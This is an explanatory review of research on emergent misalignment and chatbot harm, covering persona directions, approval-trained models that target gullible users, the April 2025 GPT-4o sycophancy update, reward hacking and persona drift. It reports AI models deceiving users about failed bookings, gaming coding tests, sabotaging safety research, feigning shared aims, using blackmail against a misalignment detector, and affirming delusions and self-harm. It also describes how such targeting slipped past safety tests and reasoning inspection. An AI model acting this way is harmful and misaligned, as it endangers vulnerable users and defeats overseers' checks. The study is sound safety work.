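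The removal result has other possible explanations. Without the subspace, the model also failed to learn the bad advice it was being trained to give, so removal may have stopped it from representing a bad adviser at all, leaving no narrow lesson to generalize. Nadaf also didn't check that the random subspace carried as much of the network's normal activity, so removing it may have been less disruptive. A reduced ability to write as the Assistant does not seem to explain the result, since the rate still fell to zero when Nadaf left the direction that tracks the Assistant persona in place.

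Timing made a large difference. Removing the subspace from an already misaligned model eliminated only about 36 per cent of its misaligned answers. Attempts to edit the subspace out of the weights after training failed, and in one case about 97 per cent of the persona pattern formed again inside the subspace Nadaf had cleared. The persona may be important for learning to misbehave, but other parts of the network can also produce the behaviour once the model has learned it.

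Nadaf removed the persona direction during training and Anthropic added it, yet both prevented misalignment. This may be because moving the weights towards the persona does little to reduce the training loss when the direction is unavailable or already supplied. Nadaf cites an experiment by Drake and Eberstadt that fits this explanation. They pushed a model away from the persona direction during harmful training, and its misalignment rate rose from 24 to 51 per cent, perhaps because training compensated for the push.

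Nadaf's evidence on intent is mixed. With identical code in the training examples, the first training step moved the model slightly further towards misaligned answers when the user had not asked for the flaw in the code. But after training, the model trained on requested flaws gave misaligned answers at least as often as the model trained on unrequested ones. Betley and colleagues had found that it did so less often in GPT-4o, and nobody has explained the difference.

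### One character or several?

Some misaligned models describe a persona in their own words. When Wang and colleagues rewarded OpenAI's o3-mini for bad answers, its written reasoning sometimes referred to a "bad boy persona" or to characters from well-known jailbreaks. Light retraining also undid the damage quickly. After only 35 steps of training on secure code, GPT-4o gave almost no misaligned answers, as one would expect if the usual Assistant had remained available. (The effect of answer length that *An Emergent Mirage* found is a reason for some caution about such quick recoveries.)

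But Li and colleagues found that the direction responsible for harm in one model may or may not work in another, depending on the training data. This would be unexpected if all these models had acquired the same character. In Olmo, the directions for harmful medical and harmful financial advice were very similar, with a cosine similarity of 0.77, where 1 means identical and 0 unrelated. The similarity between the directions for harmful medical advice and insecure code was −0.04. Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on harmful medical advice made it more misaligned.

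Nadaf did find nearly the same direction in three separately trained models, with an average similarity of 0.90. But those models were trained on medical, financial and sports advice, which share a format, so the two studies may not disagree. The toxic persona feature was active both in GPT-4o models trained on advice and in the one trained on code, but the code model differed most from the others in which features were active and how it misbehaved.

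In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) trained Qwen 2.5 32B on six kinds of harmful data. They showed each resulting model descriptions of a well-behaved AI and a harmful one and asked which it resembled. They also asked each model 350 questions, ten times each, and counted how many questions received at least one harmful answer.

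| Training data | Chose the harmful description (per cent) | Questions with at least one harmful answer in ten (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| Financial, medical or sports advice | 96–100 | 87–93 |
| Insecure code | 0 | 65 |
| Legal advice | 0 | 92 |
| Security advice | 0 | 97 |

The models trained on legal and security advice were among the most harmful, but their answers always described them as similar to the well-behaved AI. The researchers also showed each model one of its own answers beside an invented alternative and asked which it would be more likely to give. The financial model picked its own very harmful answers 99 per cent of the time. The insecure-code model picked its own very harmful answers only 14 per cent of the time, but its harmless ones 97 per cent of the time. Llama 3.1 70B showed a similar but weaker split.

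These results rule out a single persona that behaves harmfully and always describes itself as harmful. In a preliminary analysis, Weckauff and colleagues also found that the directions for harmful behaviour and for a model's description of itself were almost at right angles, so training can change one without changing the other much. This suggests that asking a model whether it is safe is a poor way to find out.

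*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* proposes that harmful training also damages a model's ability to keep personas apart. The researchers had four models answer a moral questionnaire as 100 characters. After training on insecure code, GPT-4o gave an answer at one end of the scale 73 per cent of the time, up from 19 per cent. Its characters had become cruder, with fewer moderate opinions. Training on secure code also raised the figure, to 48 per cent, so part of the change came from fine-tuning on code in general.

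The answers also became less stable when the models played the same character repeatedly. By the study's measure, stability fell by an average of 75 per cent after training on insecure code and 60 per cent after training on secure code. Inside Qwen3, the activations for different characters varied along fewer directions after harmful training, but the difference from the secure-code model was small outside the final layers. These results are some evidence of damage, but they don't explain why the answers become malicious, since a model that has trouble keeping characters apart could just as well become bland.

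Another questionnaire result doesn't fit the idea that the models simply took on a villain's character. The original models rated care and fairness as unimportant when playing toxic characters, but the models trained on insecure code, answering as themselves, mostly still rated both highly. Like the insecure-code model that described itself as similar to a well-behaved AI, they expressed good values while giving harmful answers elsewhere.

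The persona account could still hold if these models had learned to write as a hypocrite. Someone who hides flaws in a customer's code is unlikely to admit to being untrustworthy. The training data gives this idea some support. Safety filters flagged most of the bad medical and financial advice that Villegas-Suarez and colleagues checked, while the creators of the legal and security data had removed openly harmful answers. Models may therefore admit to being harmful if the harm in their training data was open, but deny it if the harm was concealed. To test this, researchers could train one copy of a model on openly harmful answers and another on subtly harmful answers to the same medical questions, then ask each copy what kind of AI it is.

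## Can training for approval or reward teach a model to target people?

In simulations, training for approval can teach a model to target people. When researchers trained chatbots on the approval of simulated users, the models encouraged harmful behaviour in users who welcomed it and gave everyone else sound advice. ChatGPT became too agreeable after OpenAI changed its training rewards in April 2025, but nobody has shown that it singled out vulnerable users.

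### How rewards differ from examples

In most experiments on emergent misalignment, researchers supplied the bad answers. Reward training doesn't need them, because it works on replies that the model has written itself. In one common method, the model writes a group of replies to the same prompt, and the change in each reply's probability depends on its advantage:

advantage = (reward of this reply − average reward of the group) / spread of the rewards

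Suppose a user wants to gamble his savings, and the model writes four replies. He gives 5 points to each of the three that advise against it and 9 to the one that encourages him. The encouraging reply scores above the average of 6 and the others score below it, so training makes encouragement more probable. The calculation leaves out his reasons for the scores and what happens to his savings. Training also reinforces harm that a rater fails to notice. If a chatbot falsely claims to have booked a flight, and the user can't see that the booking failed, the user may score the false claim as highly as a truthful reply.

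In a chat, the prompt contains information about the user. If x stands for everything the model has read so far, the earlier formula for where reward training would end becomes:

π(y | x) ∝ ρ(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β )

This applies separately to every x. If a gullible user rewards encouragement and a cautious one rewards honesty, the highest-scoring model encourages the first and is honest with the second. As long as the model can tell the two kinds of user apart, the proportion of gullible users doesn't change which model scores highest, though it does affect how easily real training produces that model.

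### Chatbots trained to please simulated users

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) appears to be the first paper to demonstrate this in a controlled experiment. The researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training, on four kinds of conversation.

| Conversation | The user's situation | What the model learned to do |
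|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Wants support for a harmful habit, such as gambling | Encourage the habit |
| Booking | Wants a ticket, but the booking tool fails out of sight | Claim success, or talk the user out of booking |
| Advice | Is unsure whether to try something risky | Leave out the drawbacks |
| Politics | Reveals a political view in a question | Agree strongly, however extreme the view |

Language models played the users and rated the replies from 1 to 10. In each round, the researchers trained the model on the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In one therapy conversation, a pharmacist addicted to lottery tickets was considering selling medicine from her workplace to pay for more. The trained model called the plan clever and said it was proud of her.

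At first, every simulated user rewarded harmful replies. Williams and colleagues considered this unrealistic for therapy, since many people value hard truths, so they divided the users into two groups. "Gameable" users gave good ratings to harmful encouragement, and their profiles described them as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The other users' profiles described them as independent. Even when only 2 per cent of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage harmful habits in them while behaving appropriately with the rest. When the researchers gave it two profiles that differed only in these traits, it gave opposite advice. This is direct evidence that the model fitted its harmful advice to the reader.

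The model also learned to target people without being told that anyone was gullible. In another version, gameable users liked red and the others liked blue, and the model learned to target people who liked red. It learned this faster than when the profiles mentioned gullibility, perhaps because its safety training made it more careful with users described as gullible. A model can therefore learn to target people without understanding vulnerability, as long as it has a clue that predicts which users will reward harm.

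In a version with identical opening messages and no profiles, the model could distinguish the groups only through conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75 per cent of conversations with gameable users and 20 per cent of those with the others. Some such mistakes are to be expected when a model is uncertain. Suppose gameable users rate encouragement 9 and honesty 5, while the others rate encouragement 2 and honesty 8 (all invented figures). If q is the probability that a user is gameable, encouragement earns more on average when:

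9q + 2(1 − q) > 5q + 8(1 − q), or q > 0.6

A model trained on these ratings should encourage anyone it represents as more than 60 per cent likely to be gameable, including some who aren't. If only 2 per cent of users are gameable, a clue would have to be more than 73 times as common among them as among other users to raise that probability above 60 per cent. The profiles in the main experiment gave a very clear clue. Real users' messages would usually be more ambiguous, which should make a small minority harder to target, although a long chat history could provide many weaker clues.

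The simulations were unrealistic in other ways too. The booking tool always failed, and users who took the risky action in the advice conversations then had a good experience. Williams and colleagues wanted to show that such behaviour could emerge, not to estimate how often it does. They found similar behaviour in three of Google's Gemma 2 models, the largest with 27 billion parameters, so it was not limited to one small model.

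### Safeguards that failed

Williams and colleagues mixed ordinary safety training into every round. Even when it made up 75 per cent of the data, it did little to reduce harmful behaviour in the therapy conversations. But it improved the model's scores on standard safety tests, so a developer relying on those tests could have concluded that the problem was solved.

The researchers also had GPT-4o mini remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but no version of the filter worked best in every setting. In the booking conversations, filtering stopped the model from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but the model learned to discourage people from booking at all, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. A filter removes only the harm it detects, so training can still reinforce any harmful behaviour it misses that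 earns a good rating.

Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language often showed little or no change after the harmful training. When only 2 per cent of users were gameable, the trained model scored the same as the original. The model trained on poisonous fish recipes had similarly passed ordinary tests.

Reading the model's reasoning would not have been a reliable safeguard either. When the researchers had a model trained on therapy conversations write out its reasoning before replying, it almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user.

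### Competing for customers and voters

Later work found that training for approval can also increase deception aimed at a whole audience. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. Language models playing 20 people chose between competing texts, and the researchers trained each model on the majority's choices. In one version, they also trained it to predict the audience's comments. The table shows how often GPT-4o detected harmful content before and after this version of the training.

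| Harmful content | Qwen, before and after (per cent) | Llama, before and after (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading product claims | 0.9 → 1.3 | 2.3 → 2.6 |
| Populist election rhetoric | 26.7 → 29.9 | 23.0 → 25.0 |
| Election disinformation | 5.7 → 7.2 | 5.1 → 6.4 |
| Posts encouraging unsafe behaviour | 1.6 → 1.9 | 1.0 → 1.4 |
| Social media disinformation | 1.7 → 4.8 | 7.8 → 5.5 |

Qwen's social media disinformation rose from under 2 to under 5 per cent. El and Zou correctly describe this as a 188.6 per cent increase, though that figure sounds more dramatic. Llama's disinformation fell. The other results in the table are fairly small increases, which occurred even though the researchers had told the models to be truthful.

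The experiment doesn't show targeting of individuals, because everyone in the audience read the same texts. It is also unclear whether deception won approval. With the simpler training method, Qwen's misleading product claims rose from 0.9 to 1.4 per cent, but its pitches barely did better than before. In a test with real people, participants preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions to the original model's in 56 per cent of 925 comparisons. This suggests that success with simulated customers can carry over to real ones, but it doesn't show whether the misleading claims helped.

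### Do human raters prefer flattery?

The simulations assume that some people reward harmful agreement. According to *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 50 per cent more than humans did, even when users described deceiving or manipulating someone. The evidence that the human ratings used in post-training cause this is weaker than one might expect.

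*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three collections of human choices between chatbot replies. It measured how much more often people preferred the more agreeable reply than the less agreeable one. The difference was 10.6 percentage points among crowdworkers, 8.6 points on Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote on replies, and only 1.5 points among annotators from five countries. Much of this preference was for replies that agreed with correct claims.

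But the averages combine very different results. When users made mistaken claims about moral or personal matters, Chatbot Arena's voters favoured agreement by 23.4 points, while the annotators from five countries slightly preferred disagreement. Whether human feedback rewards flattery seems to depend on who gives it and what they are asked to judge.

Another possible source is the automated judge that developers often use in place of human raters. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small Llama model with judges whose scoring rules emphasised values such as empathy and social harmony. The model agreed inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often than models trained with rules that played down these values. The effect was modest, and the researchers had deliberately chosen values likely to cause it. Randomly chosen values sometimes increased inappropriate agreement and sometimes reduced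 it.

These findings weaken the claim that human raters generally teach models to flatter, but they don't contradict the simulations of targeting. A small minority can reward harmful encouragement even if the average rater doesn't. Users also reveal far more about themselves than paid annotators do. Annotators are usually anonymous to the model, as Williams and colleagues point out, so it can learn what pleases them on average but not how to exploit a particular one.

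### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. In one exchange that *The User Is Always… a Genius!* attributes to Bloomberg, someone pretending to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations celebrating hunger, and ChatGPT supplied them. By 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's hidden instructions that night and began restoring the previous version the next day.

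OpenAI's first explanation, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, was that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Its more detailed second account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), identifies a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The model update also changed how the model used memory and newer data. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

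A new signal can have this effect even if the old one stays the same. Suppose the main signal gives an honest reply 8 points and a flattering one 6, while users give them 6 and 9. If the users' ratings have weight w and the main signal has weight 1 − w, honesty's lead over flattery is:

2(1 − w) − 3w = 2 − 5w

Training favours honest replies when w is below 0.4 and flattering ones when it is above. A modest change in weights could therefore switch which kind it favours, without anyone deciding to reward flattery. The numbers here are invented, and OpenAI has not published its own.

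OpenAI's release checks had the same weakness as the new reward, because they also relied partly on user approval. A small group of users tried the model before release and seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy, and it went ahead with the release because the users' results were positive.

This is better evidence about real products than any simulation, but it comes from OpenAI's own early assessment, and the company did not publish an experiment that isolated the cause. The episode supports the idea that rewarding approval can make a chatbot encourage harmful behaviour. OpenAI did not say that the model treated vulnerable users differently, so the episode is not evidence of the selective targeting that Williams and colleagues found.

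### From cheating on code to harming people

Hardly any user would give a thumbs-up to Gemini's message telling a student to die, so training for approval is a poor explanation for open hostility. But rewards can also lead to harm that no user wants through reward hacking, where a model earns a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task.

In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models became broadly misaligned after learning to cheat on coding tasks. According to *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026), the models went on to sabotage safety research, reason about harmful goals and pretend to share their developers' aims, although nobody had rewarded them for doing these things.

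Jose and Stastny reproduced the effect in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They gave it 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests, so that honest solutions failed, and told it about ways to cheat. By the end of training, which took only 24 steps, the models that learned to cheat did so almost every time. The researchers then tested them in situations unrelated to programming. In one, the model worked for a trading firm and could expand its role by framing a human colleague for breaking financial rules. In another, it could use blackmail to stop a system for detecting misalignment from being introduced.

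Misalignment rose as the models learned to cheat, but it didn't rise in training runs where they never learned to cheat. The scenarios show that training on programming can make a model more willing to harm a particular person. Because they supplied the victims and the motives, they don't show that a cheating model would look for someone to harm in an ordinary chat.

Fixing the flaws so that cheating no longer worked largely prevented the effect. So did inoculation prompting, which here meant telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this case. With that instruction, the model still cheated, but its misalignment was close to that of models that had never cheated.

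Jose and Stastny also tried to teach the model in advance that cheating was acceptable, using about 56,000 invented documents. The model then spoke favourably of cheating, even when challenged, but its statements were a poor guide to its behaviour after further training. When it learned to cheat, it became more misaligned than it had without the documents. The four training runs with the documents scored between 0.37 and 0.55 on a combined score where higher is worse, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the five runs without them. The researchers suggest that the documents strengthened an existing link between cheating and other bad behaviour instead of breaking it.

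The size of the effect varies widely. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, trained four other models for the UK's AI Security Institute. All four learned to cheat when told how, but the misalignment results were inconsistent. The worst of these runs averaged only 6.4 per cent misaligned behaviour across the tests, although that model framed its colleague in 27 per cent of trials. Inoculation prompting had no measurable benefit, perhaps because most of the rates were already low.

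### What is known about commercial training

Companies have an incentive to train chatbots on user feedback because it costs almost nothing to collect and satisfied users are more likely to return. That incentive is not evidence that a company has trained a chatbot this way, or that doing so caused a particular harm. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) reports that many people in online discussions believe companies make chatbots flattering on purpose to keep users engaged. This belief reflects how the chatbots come across to people and is not evidence of how they were trained.

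The strongest public evidence of such training comes from smaller companies. Chai Research, which runs a chatbot app, published a paper in 2023 on rewarding chatbots for engagement with millions of users. Williams and colleagues noticed that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do serious harm had occurred on some of the few platforms publicly known to train on user feedback. In one case, a man died by suicide after conversations with a chatbot on Chai's app, and his widow blamed the chatbot. The researchers thought the published messages resembled their own models' replies and could have resulted from training for engagement.

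That is a reason to investigate, but two other explanations are possible. Companion apps may attract more lonely or distressed people than other chatbots do, and their models may have started with less safety training. Lawsuits also allege that some chatbots were designed for engagement, but those allegations don't establish how rewards affected the models. A company could test whether training on user feedback causes targeting by comparing a model from just before that training with one from just after. It would send both models the same messages with different user profiles, and check whether the second had become more harmful only towards the users most likely to reward it.

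## How does a harmful suggestion come to fit one person?

A chatbot's suggestion can fit one person because the model generates each token based on the whole conversation, including what the person has disclosed and what the chatbot has already written. In emotional conversations, the same process can move the model away from its usual Assistant persona or lead it to continue a dangerous story. Real chat logs contain many examples of this, but researchers can't tell from them how much the chatbot changed what people believed or did.

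### What the model reads before each word

When a user sends a message, the program also gives the model the developer's hidden instructions, the earlier messages and replies, and sometimes notes saved from previous chats. All of this affects the probability of every token in the reply.

In an invented conversation about gardening, a woman writes that she has a bad knee and wants to grow vegetables. People who write advice for gardeners with bad knees tend to recommend raised beds, so mentioning her knee makes the word "raised" more probable, and the chatbot suggests a raised bed. She replies that a robin watches her from the handle of her spade every morning, and the chatbot jokes that the robin must be the foreman.

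Next, she asks what to plant in March. The chatbot recommends broad beans because she can pick them without much bending, and adds that the foreman should approve. It mentions bending because of her first message, and the foreman because of a joke it made in its previous reply. If sampling had produced a different reply there, the chatbot probably wouldn't have mentioned a foreman.

A few days later she writes that she overslept, and asks whether the foreman minded. The conversation now reads like a running joke between friends, so a likely reply is that he waited until nine and left in a huff, though the chatbot could instead say that it can't see her garden. The likely reply is false but harmless, since she knows it is a game. If she had begun to believe that the robin carried messages from her late husband, the same reply could do real damage, even though what she had written up to that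 point might look much the same.

If she had mentioned an allergy to bee stings instead of a bad knee, the model should rarely mention bending and should warn about flowering plants more often. Reddy had given Gemini only coursework, which may be why its hostile message contained nothing about him.

### What users reveal without saying it

A user who mentions the school run probably has children, and a model can pick up such clues. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) was an early study of how well language models infer personal attributes from text they are given, as opposed to recalling facts from their training data. It concluded that models could do this on a scale that had not been possible before. Neither the models' safety training nor anonymising the text was an effective defence. Removing a name leaves the writer's vocabulary, working hours and local references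 in place.

Staab and colleagues also examined chatbots designed to draw out personal information with seemingly harmless questions. Most chatbots get such information without asking, because people who want advice explain their circumstances.

A model might be able to guess a user's age when asked and still make no use of it in ordinary replies. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024) describes ways to read and control a chatbot's internal model of the user. Control is more informative than reading because, like steering, it can show whether the chatbot's advice depends on that representation. The researchers built the readings into a dashboard that people used while they chatted. They didn't expect the readings to be perfectly reliable, and compared them to early car fuel gauges, which swung about as the car moved but were still useful.

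The simulations by Williams and colleagues are better evidence that a model can use such a representation harmfully. Their chatbot gave opposite advice to two users whose profiles differed only in gullibility and dependence. However, a chatbot also needs to recognise distress to respond to it with care, so preventing a model from inferring anything about its users would remove a safeguard as well as the risk.

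### How a conversation moves a model away from the Assistant

A user's messages can also affect which persona the model adopts. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) measured this in three downloadable models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B).

They first mapped the characters that the models could play. Each model answered 240 questions as each of 275 characters, such as a reviewer, a consultant, a ghost and a bard, with five versions of the instructions for each character. The researchers averaged the activations over the answers in which the model had taken on the role, much as Anthropic had done to obtain persona vectors, and looked for the direction in which the characters differed most. In all three models, this direction had fantastical characters at one end and reviewers, evaluators and consultants at the other. The usual Assistant lay almost at the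 consultants' extreme. Lu and colleagues then defined a similar direction more simply:

Assistant Axis = average activations as the Assistant − average activations as the other characters

The further a reply's activations lie along this axis, the more the model is acting as its usual Assistant. Part of the axis seems to come from pretraining. When the researchers steered two base models towards the Assistant end, the models more often described themselves as having supportive jobs, such as therapist or consultant, and less often as having a religious purpose.

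Lu and colleagues had other language models play the user to find out which conversations move a model along the axis. They ran 100 conversations of up to 15 turns in each of four areas. Conversations about coding and writing kept the models near the Assistant end. Therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI moved all three models well away from it, whichever model played the user. The researchers also sorted individual messages by where the next reply fell on the axis.

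| Messages that kept the model near the Assistant | Messages that moved it away |
|---|---|
| Requests for a limited task, such as a checklist | Pressure to reflect on its own nature |
| Technical questions | Demands to describe what it experiences |
| Requests to edit a text | Requests to write in a particular voice |
| Practical how-to questions | Disclosures of emotional vulnerability |

The movement that Lu and colleagues call "persona drift" does not seem to gather its own momentum. The content of the latest user message accounted for 53 to 77 per cent of the variation in where the next reply fell, but only 10 per cent of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. A model may therefore seem to drift steadily because the user's messages are becoming more personal. In one conversation, a jailbreak made Qwen play a broker of inside information. After several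 ordinary requests for explanations, Qwen returned to its usual range, and it refused the next harmful request in half of the samples.

Leaving the Assistant persona did not always lead to harm. In a further test, the researchers gave each model a role and an unrelated question, then followed its answer with a harmful request. The further the first answer was from the Assistant end, the more often the model complied, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. Replies near the Assistant end were very rarely harmful. But models complied more often when playing a demon than when playing an angel, even though the two roles were about equally far from the Assistant. Moving away from the Assistant seems to remove some protection, while the new character affects what the model does instead.

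The most worrying examples came from simulated users who weren't trying to get bad advice. One believed they were uncovering a new kind of mind in Qwen and mentioned that their family was worried. Qwen replied that they weren't losing touch with reality, and said of a relative that "she can't see what you see". This turned the family's concern into another reason for the user to feel special. In another conversation, Qwen promised to be with a user forever as the user cut themselves off from other people. Llama responded approvingly when a user in distress spoke of leaving the world behind, and missed the signs of an emergency.

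Lu and colleagues tried to prevent this by limiting how far the activations could move, a method they call activation capping:

h′ = h − v · min(v·h − τ, 0)

Here h is the list of activations, v is the Assistant Axis, scaled to length 1, and τ is the lowest position allowed along that axis. Suppose τ is 5. If the activations reach only 3, the minimum is −2, so the formula adds 2v and brings them back to 5. If they reach 7, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes. The formula therefore leaves ordinary replies mostly unchanged, an advantage over steering every reply by the same amount.

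With the best settings for Qwen and Llama, capping reduced harmful replies by nearly 60 per cent without lowering the models' scores on tests of instruction-following, knowledge, maths and emotional intelligence. The researchers measured this reduction on jailbreaks that told the model to play a harmful character. For the vulnerable users, they only replayed a few conversations with capping switched on. In these replays, the models remained supportive and encouraged contact with other people. But the simulated users' messages stayed the same, so nobody knows how a real person would have responded to the more careful replies. The study did not include any frontier models.

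Reddy's session was mostly quiz questions and requests to rework text, the kinds of message that kept these three models close to the Assistant. Unless Gemini behaves very differently from them, gradual drift is a poor explanation for its hostile message.

### Nineteen people's chat logs

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examines the logs of 19 people whose chatbot use had reportedly harmed them psychologically, many of whom came from a support group. The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, mostly with GPT-4o. A language model labelled each message using 28 categories, and in a sample of 560 its labels agreed with the majority of human raters 77.9 per cent of the time.

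About 15.5 per cent of the users' messages showed delusional thinking. The chatbots attributed grand significance to the user or the conversation in 37.5 per cent of their messages, and misrepresented themselves as sentient in 21.2 per cent. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to express it within the next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply that it was sentient.

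In one exchange, a user who believed that an AI company had killed his AI girlfriend wrote that he would find a way to kill the people responsible. The chatbot suggested that he first try to bring her back, and that if he still wanted revenge afterwards, he should take it "with her beside you". This advice would make no sense to anyone else, because the chatbot made the plan by combining the girlfriend, her death and the wish for revenge, which all came from the user.

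Moore and colleagues manually checked every message that had been automatically labelled as suicidal or violent, and confirmed that 69 expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm. The chatbots acknowledged the user's feelings in 66.2 per cent of these cases, discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4 per cent, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9 per cent. For the 82 messages about violence towards others, the paper gives inconsistent figures for how often the chatbot encouraged violence, with a third of cases in one place and 17 per cent in another.

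These rates describe people selected because something had gone badly wrong, including one who had died by suicide, so they can't be used to estimate how often chatbots do this in general.

### Who keeps a delusion going?

*The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) uses logs from the same group to study how delusional statements by the user and the chatbot affected later ones. In its statistical model, each delusional statement makes further ones more likely, and this effect fades over time. The model estimates how strong each kind of effect is and how quickly it fades.

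| Influence | Initial strength | Turns until it halves | Average strength across the logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot on user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| User on their own later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot on its own later messages | 1.25 | 2.52 | 1.09 |

Effect strengths are on a logarithmic scale, where adding 1 multiplies the odds of a delusional message by about 2.7. A user's delusional message initially has a very strong effect on the chatbot, but the strength of this effect falls from 5.68 to about 0.3 after two of the chatbot's turns. The effect of the chatbot's own delusional message starts much lower but is still about 0.7 after two turns, enough to raise the typical chance of another delusional message from about 7 to 14 per cent. New messages arrive before the old effects have faded, so the effects add up.

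In these conversations, users tended to set off a delusion and chatbots tended to keep it going. Mehta and colleagues found that the strongest influence in their data was the chatbot's consistency with its own earlier statements, and they note that most public discussion blames flattery instead. The foreman in the gardening conversation persists for a similar reason.

This may not conflict with the finding that a model's position on the Assistant Axis depends mainly on the latest user message, because the two studies measure different things. A model might return to a calm, professional manner when asked a practical question and still stand by a false claim it made ten replies earlier. The simulated conversations were also far shorter than many of the real ones. Researchers could test whether the findings are compatible by replaying real conversations with the chatbot's earlier delusional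 statements edited out, then checking both what it claims and where its activations fall on the axis.

The statistical model fitted the data much better when it allowed chatbots to influence users than when it allowed only users to influence chatbots. This is evidence against the view that chatbots merely echo people who would have behaved the same way anyway. But it shows only that chatbots' statements help predict what users write later. Something the logs might not record, such as a week without sleep, could make a user's messages more delusional and also draw more delusional replies. Mehta and colleagues say that deliberately provoking delusions in an experiment would be unethical. Their labels also contain errors, because even human raters agreed only moderately about what counted as a delusion.

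### How common are such conversations?

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used a much broader sample. They had Claude models rate 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer chatbot site, for three risks: that the user would form false beliefs, hand over moral judgements to the chatbot, or hand over personal decisions and actions. The researchers call these risks "disempowerment potential" because a single conversation rarely shows what the user went on to do.

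A severe risk of false beliefs, for example because Claude had confirmed a delusion, appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Sharma and colleagues calculate that, at this rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such conversations daily. The other two severe risks were rarer. Moderate or severe risks of any kind were much more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, at about 8 per cent, than in those about software development, at under 1 per cent.

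Claude more often agreed too readily with what users already believed than invented falsehoods. In the more serious cases, the user described people and ordinary events, such as technical glitches or social media activity, and Claude agreed that these events were proof that someone was persecuting the user. Users typically encouraged this by asking for more, and the claims grew as the conversation continued.

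Suggestions that closely fit a user didn't always serve that user's interests. Some users had Claude write romantic messages for them over 50 or more exchanges, with emojis and instructions about how many hours to wait before sending. Such messages must match the user's situation in detail, but some people who sent messages drafted by Claude later regretted it and felt the words weren't their own.

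The risks rose with the user's vulnerability. Vulnerable people may have been more likely to raise delusional beliefs or ask someone else to decide for them, so this doesn't show that Claude singled them out. Sharma and colleagues also found that conversations with moderate or severe risks received more thumbs-up ratings than average, which matters if developers train on user approval.

Some conversations also contained evidence of actual harm. About 0.048 per cent contained signs that a user had adopted a false belief and acted on it, and 0.018 per cent contained signs of actions that the user regretted. The researchers consider these figures lower bounds, since people who regret following a chatbot's advice may never go back to tell it. The ratings are approximate. More than 95 per cent were within one level of a human's rating, which is a lenient standard on a four-level scale.

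### What the lawsuits allege

Several families have gone to court over harm they attribute to chatbots. *Raine v. OpenAI* (2025) concerns Adam Raine, a 16-year-old ChatGPT user. Moore and colleagues list his death among widely reported teenage suicides. In August 2025, OpenAI described changes that would make ChatGPT more empathetic, refer people to help such as crisis lines, and send conversations for human review when a user indicated a risk of physical harm. The announcement does not establish what caused any particular death.

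In February 2026, a California court in San Francisco coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI. According to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026), the plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and told people who later died how to harm themselves. They blame a "sycophantic design" and say OpenAI released the product without adequate safety testing. OpenAI describes ChatGPT as a service in its filings. Whether it is a service or a product could decide the cases, because product liability law has traditionally covered products, not services. According to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026), the families are still finding out whether the law can hold the company responsible.

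The most direct alleged example of harmful suggestions fitting one person involves Stein-Erik Soelberg, a former technology worker who killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* (2026) reports that his estate alleges ChatGPT told him he had computer chips in his brain, that people he knew were trying to assassinate him, and that his mother was spying on him. If the allegations are accurate, ChatGPT attached a general theme of persecution to particular people in his life.

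OpenAI asked a federal court to dismiss the suit by Soelberg's estate because a suit on behalf of Adams's estate was already under way in state court. Judge Richard Seeborg refused on 13 April 2026. He ruled only that both suits could continue and did not decide whether the allegations were true. He observed that whether ChatGPT caused Adams's death is not necessarily the same question as whether it caused Soelberg's suicide.

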